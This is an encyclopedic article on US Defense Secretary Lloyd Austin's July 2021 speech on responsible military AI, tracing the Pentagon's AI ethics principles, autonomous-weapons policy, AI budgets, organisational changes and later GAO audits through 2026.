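# Lloyd Austin's July 2021 speech on responsible military AI

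## The summit and what Austin said

On 13 July 2021 Lloyd Austin, then the US Secretary of Defense, gave a half-hour speech in Washington on how the American military would use artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke at the Global Emerging Technology Summit, a one-day conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Austin said the United States would compete with China in AI without giving up safety, ethics or democratic values. He presented AI as part of a new approach to deterring war and said the Pentagon's AI centre would receive nearly $1.5 billion over five years.

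Austin is a retired four-star general who spent 41 years in the Army. He commanded US forces in Iraq and later Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. He became President Joe Biden's Secretary of Defense in January 2021, less than six months before the speech, and held the office until January 2025. The secretary runs the Defense Department, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters. The department has had the secondary title "Department of War" since September 2025.

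### The commission and its summit

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018 as an independent advisory body. The host of the event transcribed in Brookings' *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021) said the commission's task was to examine where AI stood in national security and to develop policies that would keep the American lead in research, improve international cooperation and advance shared principles for ethical use. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The commission began work in March 2019 and had received more than 200 briefings, some of them classified, by that November.

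The commissioners approved their final report in March 2021. It contains more than 100 recommendations, and *NSCAI to convene 'Global Emerging Technology Summit'* (Doubleday, 2021) notes that they framed most of it around competition with China for supremacy in AI. They recommended that the military and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025. According to Federal News Network, they wanted to achieve this through faster funding for AI research and a workforce that understood the technology better.

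By July, the Pentagon had already followed one of the advisory commission's nonbinding recommendations. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which led the adoption of AI across the department in 2021, now reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks. Austin confirmed the change in his speech.

The commission had announced the summit on 18 May, when Schmidt said it aimed to bring public and private leaders together to seek ways to advance prosperity, security and innovation through international partnerships. Washington was still lifting its pandemic restrictions, and Doubleday could not yet say whether anyone would attend in person. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that Austin had a live audience. According to ShareAmerica, it was made up of government and private-sector officials and others interested in new technology and free societies. CSET,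 a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the summit a capstone to the commission's work, and the commission dissolved on 1 October.

Senator Mark Warner, chair of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, opened the conference. From the Biden administration, besides Austin, came:

- Antony Blinken, Secretary of State
- Gina Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce
- Jake Sullivan, National Security Advisor
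- Eric Lander, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

Senators Chuck Schumer, Joni Ernst and Todd Young also spoke. Peterson (2021), in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*, calls the summit an international conference. Its foreign speakers included Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister of New Zealand, and Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice president of the European Commission. Leaders from India, Japan, Australia, South Korea and NATO also took part.

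### The record of the speech

The Defense Department filmed Austin's remarks. The entry in its media archive, DVIDS's *Austin Speaks at AI Technology Summit* (2021), lists a running time of 29 minutes and 19 seconds but has no transcript. Another speaker's remarks are available in an official "as delivered" text, Sullivan's *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021). The following outline of Austin's speech draws on the department's own news story, Lopez's *Ethics Key to DoD AI Development* (2021), and on press reports. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021) has the longest quotations. None of these accounts gives the order in which Austin took his subjects, so the outline is arranged by subject.

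Austin gave the speech on Tuesday 13 July 2021. The department posted its video that evening, and the official photograph, DVIDS's *Secretary Austin addresses NSCAI* (2021), has the same date. *Defense Secretary Austin calls for ethical AI development* (Adamczyk, 2021), a story for the news agency UPI, puts the speech on a Wednesday. The story appeared on Wednesday 14 July, so the most likely explanation is that Adamczyk gave the day he wrote it as the day of the speech.

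The accounts agree on most of the substance and often quote the same sentences. Where they part, the differences are mostly slips, though a reader who met only one version would come away with a wrong fact:

- Johnson, writing for the trade site MeriTalk, sends the $1.5 billion to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. Federal News Network, CSET and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* all send it to the JAIC, and they are surely right.
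- Air & Space Forces Magazine attaches the department's research budget request to 2021. The request was for fiscal year 2022, as both Johnson and Federal News Network have it.
- Austin said that DARPA had more than 60 AI projects. Federal News Network describes them all as work on finding and patching weaknesses in computer security. In Losey's *Austin* (2021), a report for Military.com, the security work is only one example among the 60, which seems the more natural reading for an agency with such broad interests.

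### What Austin said

Austin said that the military would win a war if it had to fight one, but that its first goal should be to prevent conflict. He called his approach "integrated deterrence", a plan to discourage attack by combining technology, new operating concepts, allies and all domains of conflict (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). He had already used the phrase in Hawaii on 30 April, in a speech that Joint Base San Antonio reported.

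That spring Austin had approved a Joint Warfighting Concept, a plan for how the armed services would fight together, and he said AI could play a critical role in all four of its areas. The first is joint fires, in which different services strike shared targets. The second is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link sensors from every domain and use AI to interpret their data. The other two are contested logistics, which means supplying forces while an enemy tries to stop the supplies, and information advantage. Austin also called AI a "force multiplier" that would help people decide faster and more rigorously.

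**Work already under way.** The department had more than 600 AI efforts in progress, Austin said, significantly more than a year earlier. He named three:

- The AI and Data Acceleration initiative applies AI to operational data. Hicks had announced it the month before, at the meeting that JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021) describes.
- Project Salus began in March 2020 in partnership with the National Guard. It predicted shortages of water, medicine and other supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.
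- Pathfinder combines data from military, commercial and government sensors in real time, so that the department can better detect threats in the air.

These three examples are a modest sample, and none is a weapon. One is a data programme, one is for forecasting supplies, and one is for monitoring the sky.

Austin, who had recently visited DARPA, spoke about its AI Next campaign, which began in September 2018 with more than $2 billion over several years. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, DARPA divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules for machines to follow. In the second, systems learned statistical patterns from data. AI Next was meant to help produce a third, in which systems adapt to context. Austin presented this work as part of a $112 billion request to Congress for research and development, the department's largest ever, and called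 AI one of its top technology priorities.

The Pentagon calls China its "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which it measures its own progress, and Austin used the term when discussing AI. Federal News Network applied the phrase to the AI race itself, but in Austin's quoted words the challenge is China. He said China's leaders wanted global dominance in AI by 2030. According to VOA's *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence*, he also said his department urgently needed to develop AI further.

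Austin said the way to compete was through "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to build and use AI according to its ethical principles. The department had adopted five AI Ethical Principles on 21 February 2020, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In a memorandum to the department's senior leaders and commanders on 26 May 2021, Hicks had already called it imperative to match behaviour, processes and outcomes to those principles (Department of Defense, 2021). Austin promised that the military would adjust, improve or disable any system that did not behave as intended. He also used the commission's phrase "justified confidence", which means trust in an AI system based on evidence of how it performs.

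Defense Department officials were meeting several times a year with 15 allied and partner countries in the AI Partnership for Defense. Austin presented this as a way to advance international norms based on shared values, and said he expected the number of countries to "mushroom".

The money for the JAIC was meant to speed up the adoption of AI. By 2021 the JAIC had moved from running individual projects towards helping the department's many other AI offices. FedScoop's *Austin commits to $1.5B for DOD's Joint AI Center* describes its main tool, the Joint Common Foundation, as a shared platform on which developers across the department could write code and work with data. Austin said that adopting AI was not like "procuring a better tank". He also pointed to the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which the department had created in June to carry promising technology across the "valley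 of death" between a working prototype and something that troops use.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) became involved after the speech. The CDAO took over the JAIC's work in 2022. The GAO is Congress's auditor, and Congress also has the final say on the department's budget.

**People and habits.** Austin was bluntest about the department itself, which he said had a culture of risk aversion and slow procurement. He said some troops left homes full of up-to-date technology to work on "virtually obsolete laptops", and some new graduates and PhDs would never consider a career in the department. He wanted new career paths and incentives, and technical skills in basic training. This part of the speech closely follows the advice of the commission, whose members had asked for a more technically literate workforce as one of the two things needed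 to reach the 2025 goal.

Work, the commission's vice chair, raised a recent example of the buying problem, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. This was a $10 billion plan to move much of the department's computing to a commercial cloud, in data centres run by a private company. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the dispute continued until the department cancelled the contract a week before the summit. CSET reported the cancellation and the department's hopes for a more powerful replacement. Work told Austin that he seemed to have fixed JEDI at last, and added, "Man, I never thought it would end." Breaking Defense reported that Austin smiled and said nothing.

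## The pledge to use AI responsibly

At the summit, Austin recited the five AI Ethical Principles, which his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, had reissued seven weeks earlier. Her memorandum of 26 May 2021 gives the principles in full, so comparing it with the speech shows how much of the pledge Austin added to existing policy.

### The promises beside the principles

In the central passage of the speech, quoted by Breaking Defense, Austin said the Department of Defense would use AI for clearly defined purposes, would not "put up with" unintended bias and would watch for unintended consequences. He also said it would "immediately" adjust, improve or disable misbehaving systems. The table lists these promises alongside the definitions in the department's memorandum that Hicks signed.

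| Principle | Definition in Hicks's memorandum | Austin's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | None beyond the name |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | No tolerance of unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology well enough, with methods, data sources and design documents that they can audit | None beyond the name |
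| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life | Clearly defined purposes |
| Governable | Engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | A watch for unintended consequences; immediate correction or shutdown |

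Austin kept close to the written principles on defined purposes and unintended consequences, but went further on bias, at least in tone. He promised not to accept biased systems, whereas the written principle requires only deliberate steps to avoid bias, so the department could comply with it and still end up with a biased system.

The largest addition concerns shutting systems down. Governability is an engineering requirement that a deployed system can be shut off, but it doesn't require anyone to do so within any particular time. Austin promised that the department would immediately adjust or shut down a system that did not behave as intended. He did not say who would decide that a system had gone wrong, or who would monitor it closely enough to notice. "Adjust" could also mean a software fix while the system keeps running. The promise also would not cover a system that worked as intended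 and still caused harm.

Austin did not mention traceability, but his other promises depend on it. If staff cannot examine a system's data and design, they will struggle to find out whether it is biased or why it went wrong.

Austin's remaining promises lie outside the five principles. He said nothing would change America's commitment to the laws of war, and that the use of AI must "protect our rights, ensure our safety, and defend our privacy". Hicks had similarly written that the principles built on the department's existing legal and ethical rules and that its commitments included privacy and civil liberties. The laws of war already applied to the US military, whether or not it used AI. Austin's "our" presumably refers to Americans. Foreigners, who are more likely to have military AI used against them, would have to rely on the laws of war for protection.

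### The same pledge under Esper

Little of this was new with the Biden administration. The department adopted the principles under Mark Esper, a defense secretary in President Donald Trump's first term. Esper had addressed the same commission in November 2019, a week after the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory body, published its draft of the principles. He told the commissioners that he was "very pleased" with the draft and that it mostly reaffirmed principles the department had applied to other systems for years. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he also said that the United States would be the recognized world leader in military ethics, and that the department's commitment to law, ethics and duty was constant even though technology was always changing. Austin's line about the laws of war, 20 months later, is close to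 a paraphrase of that last statement.

The principles were policy by September 2020, when Esper said in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* that the US military was the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI. He also described a new Responsible AI Committee and a nine-week course, Responsible AI Champions, for staff who worked directly on AI projects. Hicks kept the course when the administration changed, and her memorandum made it the basis for training the members of a new Responsible AI Working Council.

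Esper was more concrete than Austin about lethal force. In 2019 he described a tank whose AI scans the horizon, tells a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds and swings the gun towards the most urgent threat. The "man in the loop", he said, then decides whether to pull the trigger. In 2020 he said that AI's role in lethality was to support human decision-makers, not replace them. Breaking Defense quotes Austin at length, but the quotations include nothing as direct. Esper's statements, like Austin's, were made in speeches and were not binding.

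### Responsibility and results

Losey reported for Military.com that Austin called "responsibility and results" the Defense Department's watchwords and said he did not believe "for a minute" that it had to sacrifice one for the other.

There is a decent argument for this. Troops will not use a system they do not trust, and a system that fails in the field produces no results. The department later built its plan for Responsible AI on this reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), which Congress's auditors at GAO published on 14 October 2026, summarises the reasoning as responsible practice creating trust, which overcomes hesitancy and so speeds up adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET goes further. He told Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that people should regard responsible AI as the same thing as AI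 that works in operations, because testing is how the military learns a system's strengths and limits.

Austin's own speech gives reason to doubt his claim that there is no trade-off between safeguards and results. He conceded that there were "pressures" and "tensions", and that legal and ethical evaluations of new technology "can take time". In a race with China, delay is itself a worse result. Losey also reported that Pentagon officials had resisted restrictions on AI decision-making because constraints might stop the United States from keeping up with its rivals. Those officials were assuming the trade-off that Austin denied, since they would have no military reason to refuse safeguards that never put the United States at a disadvantage.

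The claim seems right about testing, at least over the life of a system, but much weaker about limits on use. A rule against letting a machine choose its targets could rule out a weapon that works well. Anyone who wants such a rule has to accept that possible loss and argue that the rule is worth it.

### Rules for weapons

Losey's main objection was that the principles offer general concepts but no specific rules for how the military may use AI in weapons. He wrote that senior officials had repeatedly declined to accept any restriction on AI decisions, even lethal ones. He also noted critics' worry that AI would decide too fast for people to monitor or override it.

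He was right about the principles. Hicks's memorandum applies them to AI of any scale, including autonomous systems for war, but it uses the same five definitions for a drone as for payroll software. The department did have a separate policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was in force when Austin spoke. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the subject, said in a story carried by Joint Base San Antonio that the department's commitment to ethical AI rested on a whole set of policies, including the rules for developing and fielding autonomous weapons.

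The Department of Defense revised the directive on 25 January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, and the department must establish training and tactics for each system. Some autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding, and the revision clarified which ones. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

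The new directive did address part of Losey's complaint. According to the Department of Defense's summary, it required weapons that use AI to be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the department's plan for carrying them out.

The other part of the complaint still holds. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said Directive 3000.09 was meant to ensure that the department can field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs to. The directive is therefore a procedure for approving such weapons. Human judgment "over the use of force" also does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises both versions of the directive for leaving unclear what an "appropriate level" of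 judgment is and who decides. The organisation also noticed that "will" had replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had not intended a change.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the procedure works in practice, because the spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The directive also leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude software that finds possible targets for people to strike. Much of the military's AI is of this kind, including Maven, the department's flagship AI project since 2017, which picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to what is unusual.

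The directive may already have changed again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon must update the directive within 90 days, review it every year, and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the "compressed" schedule and, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), asked what the department was doing to prevent unintended harm to American troops and allies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a smaller change, updating the definitions, because nobody can agree on what an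 autonomous weapon is. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

### From plan to audit

Austin made his promises before the department had a plan for keeping them. Hicks's memorandum had set out six areas of work:

- governance
- the trust of the troops
- the process of developing and buying AI
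- the formal requirements for new systems
- cooperation with outsiders, including allies
- the workforce

It also gave the Responsible AI Working Council, a group of roughly colonel-level officials from across the department, 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan. The announcement that Hicks had signed the plan, CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), came on 22 June 2022, eight months late.

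The pathway divides the work into 64 "lines of effort". The CDAO provides guidance and policy, while the armed services and defense agencies do most of the work and find the staff for it. According to the GAO, one of the first tasks they completed was appointing officials to lead on Responsible AI.

The GAO's October 2026 report is the best available evidence of what became of the pledge. Oliverio reported that the auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed it. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a 2023 memorandum authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and that CDAO officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

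The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had prioritized other work, including guidance on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and a contribution to government-wide resources on AI risk. Officials in four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its work under the pathway. The council still has no charter, and the GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

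The meetings stopped under Austin, who was secretary until January 2025, and resumed under his successor. The gap therefore began before the change of administration, which may have prolonged it.

From June to August 2025, the auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether anyone would. Austin's promise to correct or disable misbehaving systems immediately depends on such monitoring. Four respondents said their offices had not identified the operational risks, and four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the six areas in Hicks's memorandum.

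Traceability, on which Austin had promised nothing specific, was also a problem. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms, and a Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. However, nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. The GAO cautioned against generalising from the ten cases, a small sample given that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and believed the true number was higher.

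The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email.

### Hegseth's redefinition

Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that he signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and presented it three days later at SpaceX's base in Texas. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the law. He said the department would judge models on that standard alone and would not use any that "won't allow you to fight wars".

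Hegseth's version keeps Austin's requirement of lawfulness and, in its demand for accuracy, part of his requirement of reliability. It doesn't mention being able to audit a system or shut it down. The equity principle as written concerns unintended bias and dates from Trump's first term, although Hegseth presented it as an import from diversity programmes and "social justice". An image-recognition system that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others is less accurate, which should trouble Hegseth as much as it would have troubled Austin.

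The strategy has more force than the speech because it contains orders. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The AI Ethical Principles rest on a secretary's memorandum, so the board could apparently waive them. Hegseth did not formally repeal the principles, and in October the GAO was still describing Responsible AI as the way the department implements them.

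Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to eliminate. Hegseth's own list of blockers does not mention responsible AI, but it does include "test and evaluation and certification". The wording leaves unclear whether he considered testing itself a blocker or wanted to remove obstacles to it.

Hegseth clearly disagrees with Austin's central claim that the military does not have to choose between moving quickly and using AI responsibly. He chose speed, writing that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

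### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against it in February and March 2026. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October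 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

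## Integrated deterrence and the money for AI

Austin wanted AI chiefly to help prevent a war, and he used the idea of integrated deterrence to explain how it could. He had described the idea in April in a speech in Hawaii, at a ceremony for the new head of Indo-Pacific Command, which directs US forces in the region that includes China. The prepared text, the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Remarks for the U.S. INDOPACOM Change of Command*, explains it at more length than the press reports of the July speech do.

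### How AI would deter an attack

Austin said in Hawaii that deterrence means convincing potential enemies that the consequences and risks of attacking are out of line with any benefit. He thought this logic still held but now had to work in space and cyberspace too. He wanted the Global Positioning System to keep working even if an enemy attacked it with missiles or cyber tools, so that the attacker would gain little. He also suggested that the United States could answer an incident at sea with a cyber operation hundreds of miles away, which would make the consequences of aggression harder for an enemy to predict.

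In July he described the idea through four elements, which Johnson quotes:

- working closely with friends and partners
- using some existing capabilities differently
- developing new operational concepts for things the military already does
- investing in cutting-edge capabilities in all domains

The last three come almost word for word from Austin's speech in Hawaii. Only one sentence of that speech was specifically about AI, and it concerned making decisions with "more speed and rigor". Austin said more about edge computing, or processing data where sensors collect it instead of sending it to a distant centre first. This would let the military find "ten needles in ten haystacks" and immediately share their locations with other ships, aircraft or units.

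The argument seems to be that software can pick out what matters from the data that sensors collect in every domain, so commanders can decide sooner and whichever service is best placed can act on the decision. An enemy that believes this will work would expect to gain less from a surprise attack.

The Joint Warfighting Concept applied this reasoning to combat. Vergun (2021), in *DOD Focuses on Aspirational Challenges in Future Warfighting*, reports an explanation of its four areas that General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave two weeks after Austin's speech. On logistics, Hyten said that no enemy had contested American supply lines overseas since the Second World War, and that fuel and munitions have to be delivered to remote Pacific islands. In joint fires, he wanted strikes from every domain and service, so that an enemy could not tell where they were coming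 from or defend against them. He called this a "purely aspirational requirement". Information advantage meant connecting people and systems across the services and with allies.

Hyten was most cautious about command and control. The goal was a "combat cloud" that would give commanders any information at any time and place, but he warned that an enemy might cut them off from it, leaving units to operate on their own. This weakens the case for AI as a deterrent. If American strength depends on networks, an enemy has reason to attack them first, and AI that needs a connection would fail when commanders needed it most.

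### Vagueness, and what strategy made of the idea

The Japan Times called the Hawaii speech Austin's first significant policy speech, described its goals as "broad, somewhat vague", and noted that he did not appear to prescribe specific actions. By July he could cite projects and a budget, but integrated deterrence was still vague. Nearly any purchase or exercise can count as a contribution to it, so it is hard to say what the idea rules out.

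Integrated deterrence works better as management advice than as a theory of what stops wars, and Austin's best defence is that he was speaking to commanders in Hawaii. He told them to stop treating space, cyber and nuclear deterrence as separate from other operations and to share capabilities as a matter of course, which is a meaningful instruction to a large bureaucracy. He admitted that as a general he had protected his own service's share.

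Such a theory would have to explain how the enemy learns what it faces. Austin said that deterrence rests on a "clearly understood" ability to respond, but faster decision-making, unlike an aircraft carrier, is mostly invisible until a war starts. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a partial test at best. American warnings did not prevent it, but Biden had ruled out sending troops, so the military side of integrated deterrence hardly applied.

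The idea nevertheless became official strategy. In December 2021 Austin said the coming National Defense Strategy would be built around it, according to Sherman (2021) in *Austin issues call to U.S. industry to help in contest against China*, which calls it "integrated defense". The 2022 strategy made integrated deterrence one of its three main approaches, along with "campaigning" (sustained military activity directed at strategic goals) and building lasting advantages. The Joint Warfighting Concept developed alongside it. Walsh and Huber describe the tenets that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, introduced in July 2023. One is an integrated force that combines all the services across all domains.

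The strategy that replaced it in January 2026 has four priorities: defending the US homeland, deterring China, having allies carry more of the burden, and rebuilding the defence industry. Integrated deterrence is no longer the organising idea. Officials still connect AI with deterrence, in language no more precise than Austin's. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said that an AI effort called Project Grant would move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

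### How much money it was

The nearly $1.5 billion Austin offered the JAIC over five years comes to just under $300 million a year. FedScoop put the center's recent budgets at around $200 million a year, so this was an increase of about 50 percent.

Earlier official plans had called for much less money. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a budget sheet for the JAIC, requests $208.8 million for fiscal year 2020 but lists only $34.1 million for each of the next four years. The later figures were probably placeholders. The center was still growing in early 2020, when the department expected to double its staff in the next fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*.

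The pledge would give the JAIC $300 million a year, about 0.3% of the $112 billion that the department requested for research in fiscal 2022. Federal News Network reported that about a quarter of the request, or roughly $28 billion, was for emerging technologies. The JAIC's share of that would be about 1%.

The department also worked on AI outside the JAIC, so these percentages understate the total effort. *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, gives a broader figure of $874 million for AI and machine learning across the department in fiscal 2022. Even that is less than 1% of the research request, a modest sum for what Austin called a top technology priority. The figure may leave out AI that the services were buying as part of larger weapons programmes.

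DARPA had separate funding for AI, including $2 billion for its AI Next campaign, more than the five-year pledge to the JAIC. *Today's arms race is all about AI and it's China vs America*, a story in The Register, mistakenly put the campaign at $2 million.

Congress votes on defence spending each year, so a five-year figure is a plan that later secretaries and Congresses can change. On the day of the speech, the House Appropriations Committee passed a bill with $110.4 billion for research and development, according to Johnson. The committee had cut $1.6 billion from the department's request, slightly more than Austin was promising the JAIC over five years.

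### From the JAIC to the CDAO

The JAIC did not last long enough to receive the money. The department had set it up in June 2018 under its Chief Information Officer to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Its early work included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 8 December 2021, less than five months after Austin's speech, Hicks ordered that the center be replaced.

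The new office, the CDAO, combined the JAIC with the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the office behind Advana, the department's main data-analysis platform. It began work on 1 February 2022, four months into the fiscal year whose budget Austin had been promoting. Any later money for AI adoption went to an office that also had to fund three other organisations' work, so the size of the CDAO's budget is not enough to tell whether Austin kept his pledge.

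Combining the four made sense in principle, because AI systems need good data and the JAIC did not control the department's data. Hicks had also linked AI to data in June 2021, when she launched the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, one of the projects Austin named. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021), she described it as a series of experiments that would build the basic capabilities for concepts such as Joint All-Domain Command and Control.

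The department was slow to settle what the CDAO was in charge of. Hicks had wanted a charter for the office by 1 June 2022, but in June 2024 it was still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. A 2024 DoD Inspector General evaluation of the effectiveness of the CDAO's work on AI governance found that the delay had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities and might be keeping the department from the full benefits of AI. The charter came out in November 2024. A companion directive on who does what across the department was still unfinished in August 2026, when officials told the GAO that they expected to complete it by April 2027, more than five years after the CDAO was created.

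The department also dropped the JAIC's main tool, the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for AI developers. By January 2023 it had merged key parts of the platform into Advana, and in September 2025 the CDAO confirmed to the GAO that it had stopped supporting the platform and that users had adopted alternatives. Four months later, Hegseth ordered the break-up of Advana, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. Mapes said Advana had been a "victim of its own success", with many tools that did not serve the whole department.

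In August 2025 Steve Feinberg, Hicks's successor as deputy secretary, moved the CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary. In his memo, Feinberg presented the move as a way to bring AI research closer to its use in the field. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the JAIC's first director, said the message to the force was "This isn't a priority", whatever the intent.

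Mapes argued in 2026 that the move had made AI more prominent and let the CDAO work faster, partly because it no longer had to run its own business office. He works for the CDAO, so he could hardly have said the opposite in public, but Hegseth did give the office seven "pace-setting projects" to lead. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is a discouraging precedent. It once reported to the same research chief, and senior officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence". Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary.

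Both sides may be right about different parts of the job. An office can build software well under a research chief, but it needs rank to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow common rules. The CDAO had not finished getting them to do so when it lost its direct line to the deputy secretary.

### Counting the AI projects

When Austin cited "more than 600 AI efforts," he was probably rounding the total from an inventory that Congress had required from the JAIC. The inventory listed at least 685 projects as of April 2021, according to The National Law Review's *Department of Defense Invests in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Some supported major weapon systems, including the MQ-9 drone.

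Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) breaks the list down. The Navy had 215 projects, the Air Force 80 and the Marine Corps 33, while other defense organisations had about 125. That leaves roughly 232 for the Army. Only about 39 of the Navy's projects and eight of those in the other organisations had procurement money, which buys finished equipment. Most of the AI projects Austin counted were therefore still some way from regular use.

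The inventory also left out classified projects and anything funded from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department could not yet track AI spending in that detail. The true total was therefore higher by an unknown amount. In March 2022 the GAO found that the department had no overall plan for producing a complete and accurate list. It also found that none of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources it would need.

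The GAO has since closed its recommendation on the inventory, after the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap for tracking AI investments. The recommendation was for a plan, not a finished list, so the roadmap met it. The department's later count of 378 uses of AI does not show that AI use has fallen since 2021, because it can't be compared with a count of research projects.

AI spending is also hard to track. Deltek, a company that analyses government contracts, searches the budget for AI-related programmes by keyword. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* gives a total of $20.9 billion for fiscal 2025. Because a keyword search can include whole programmes in which AI is a small part, the 24-fold difference between this total and the $874 million for fiscal 2022 may not reflect a real increase of that size. Deltek's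 figures are more useful compared with each other. The 2025 request was almost the same as the year before and $2.4 billion below the amount enacted for 2023.

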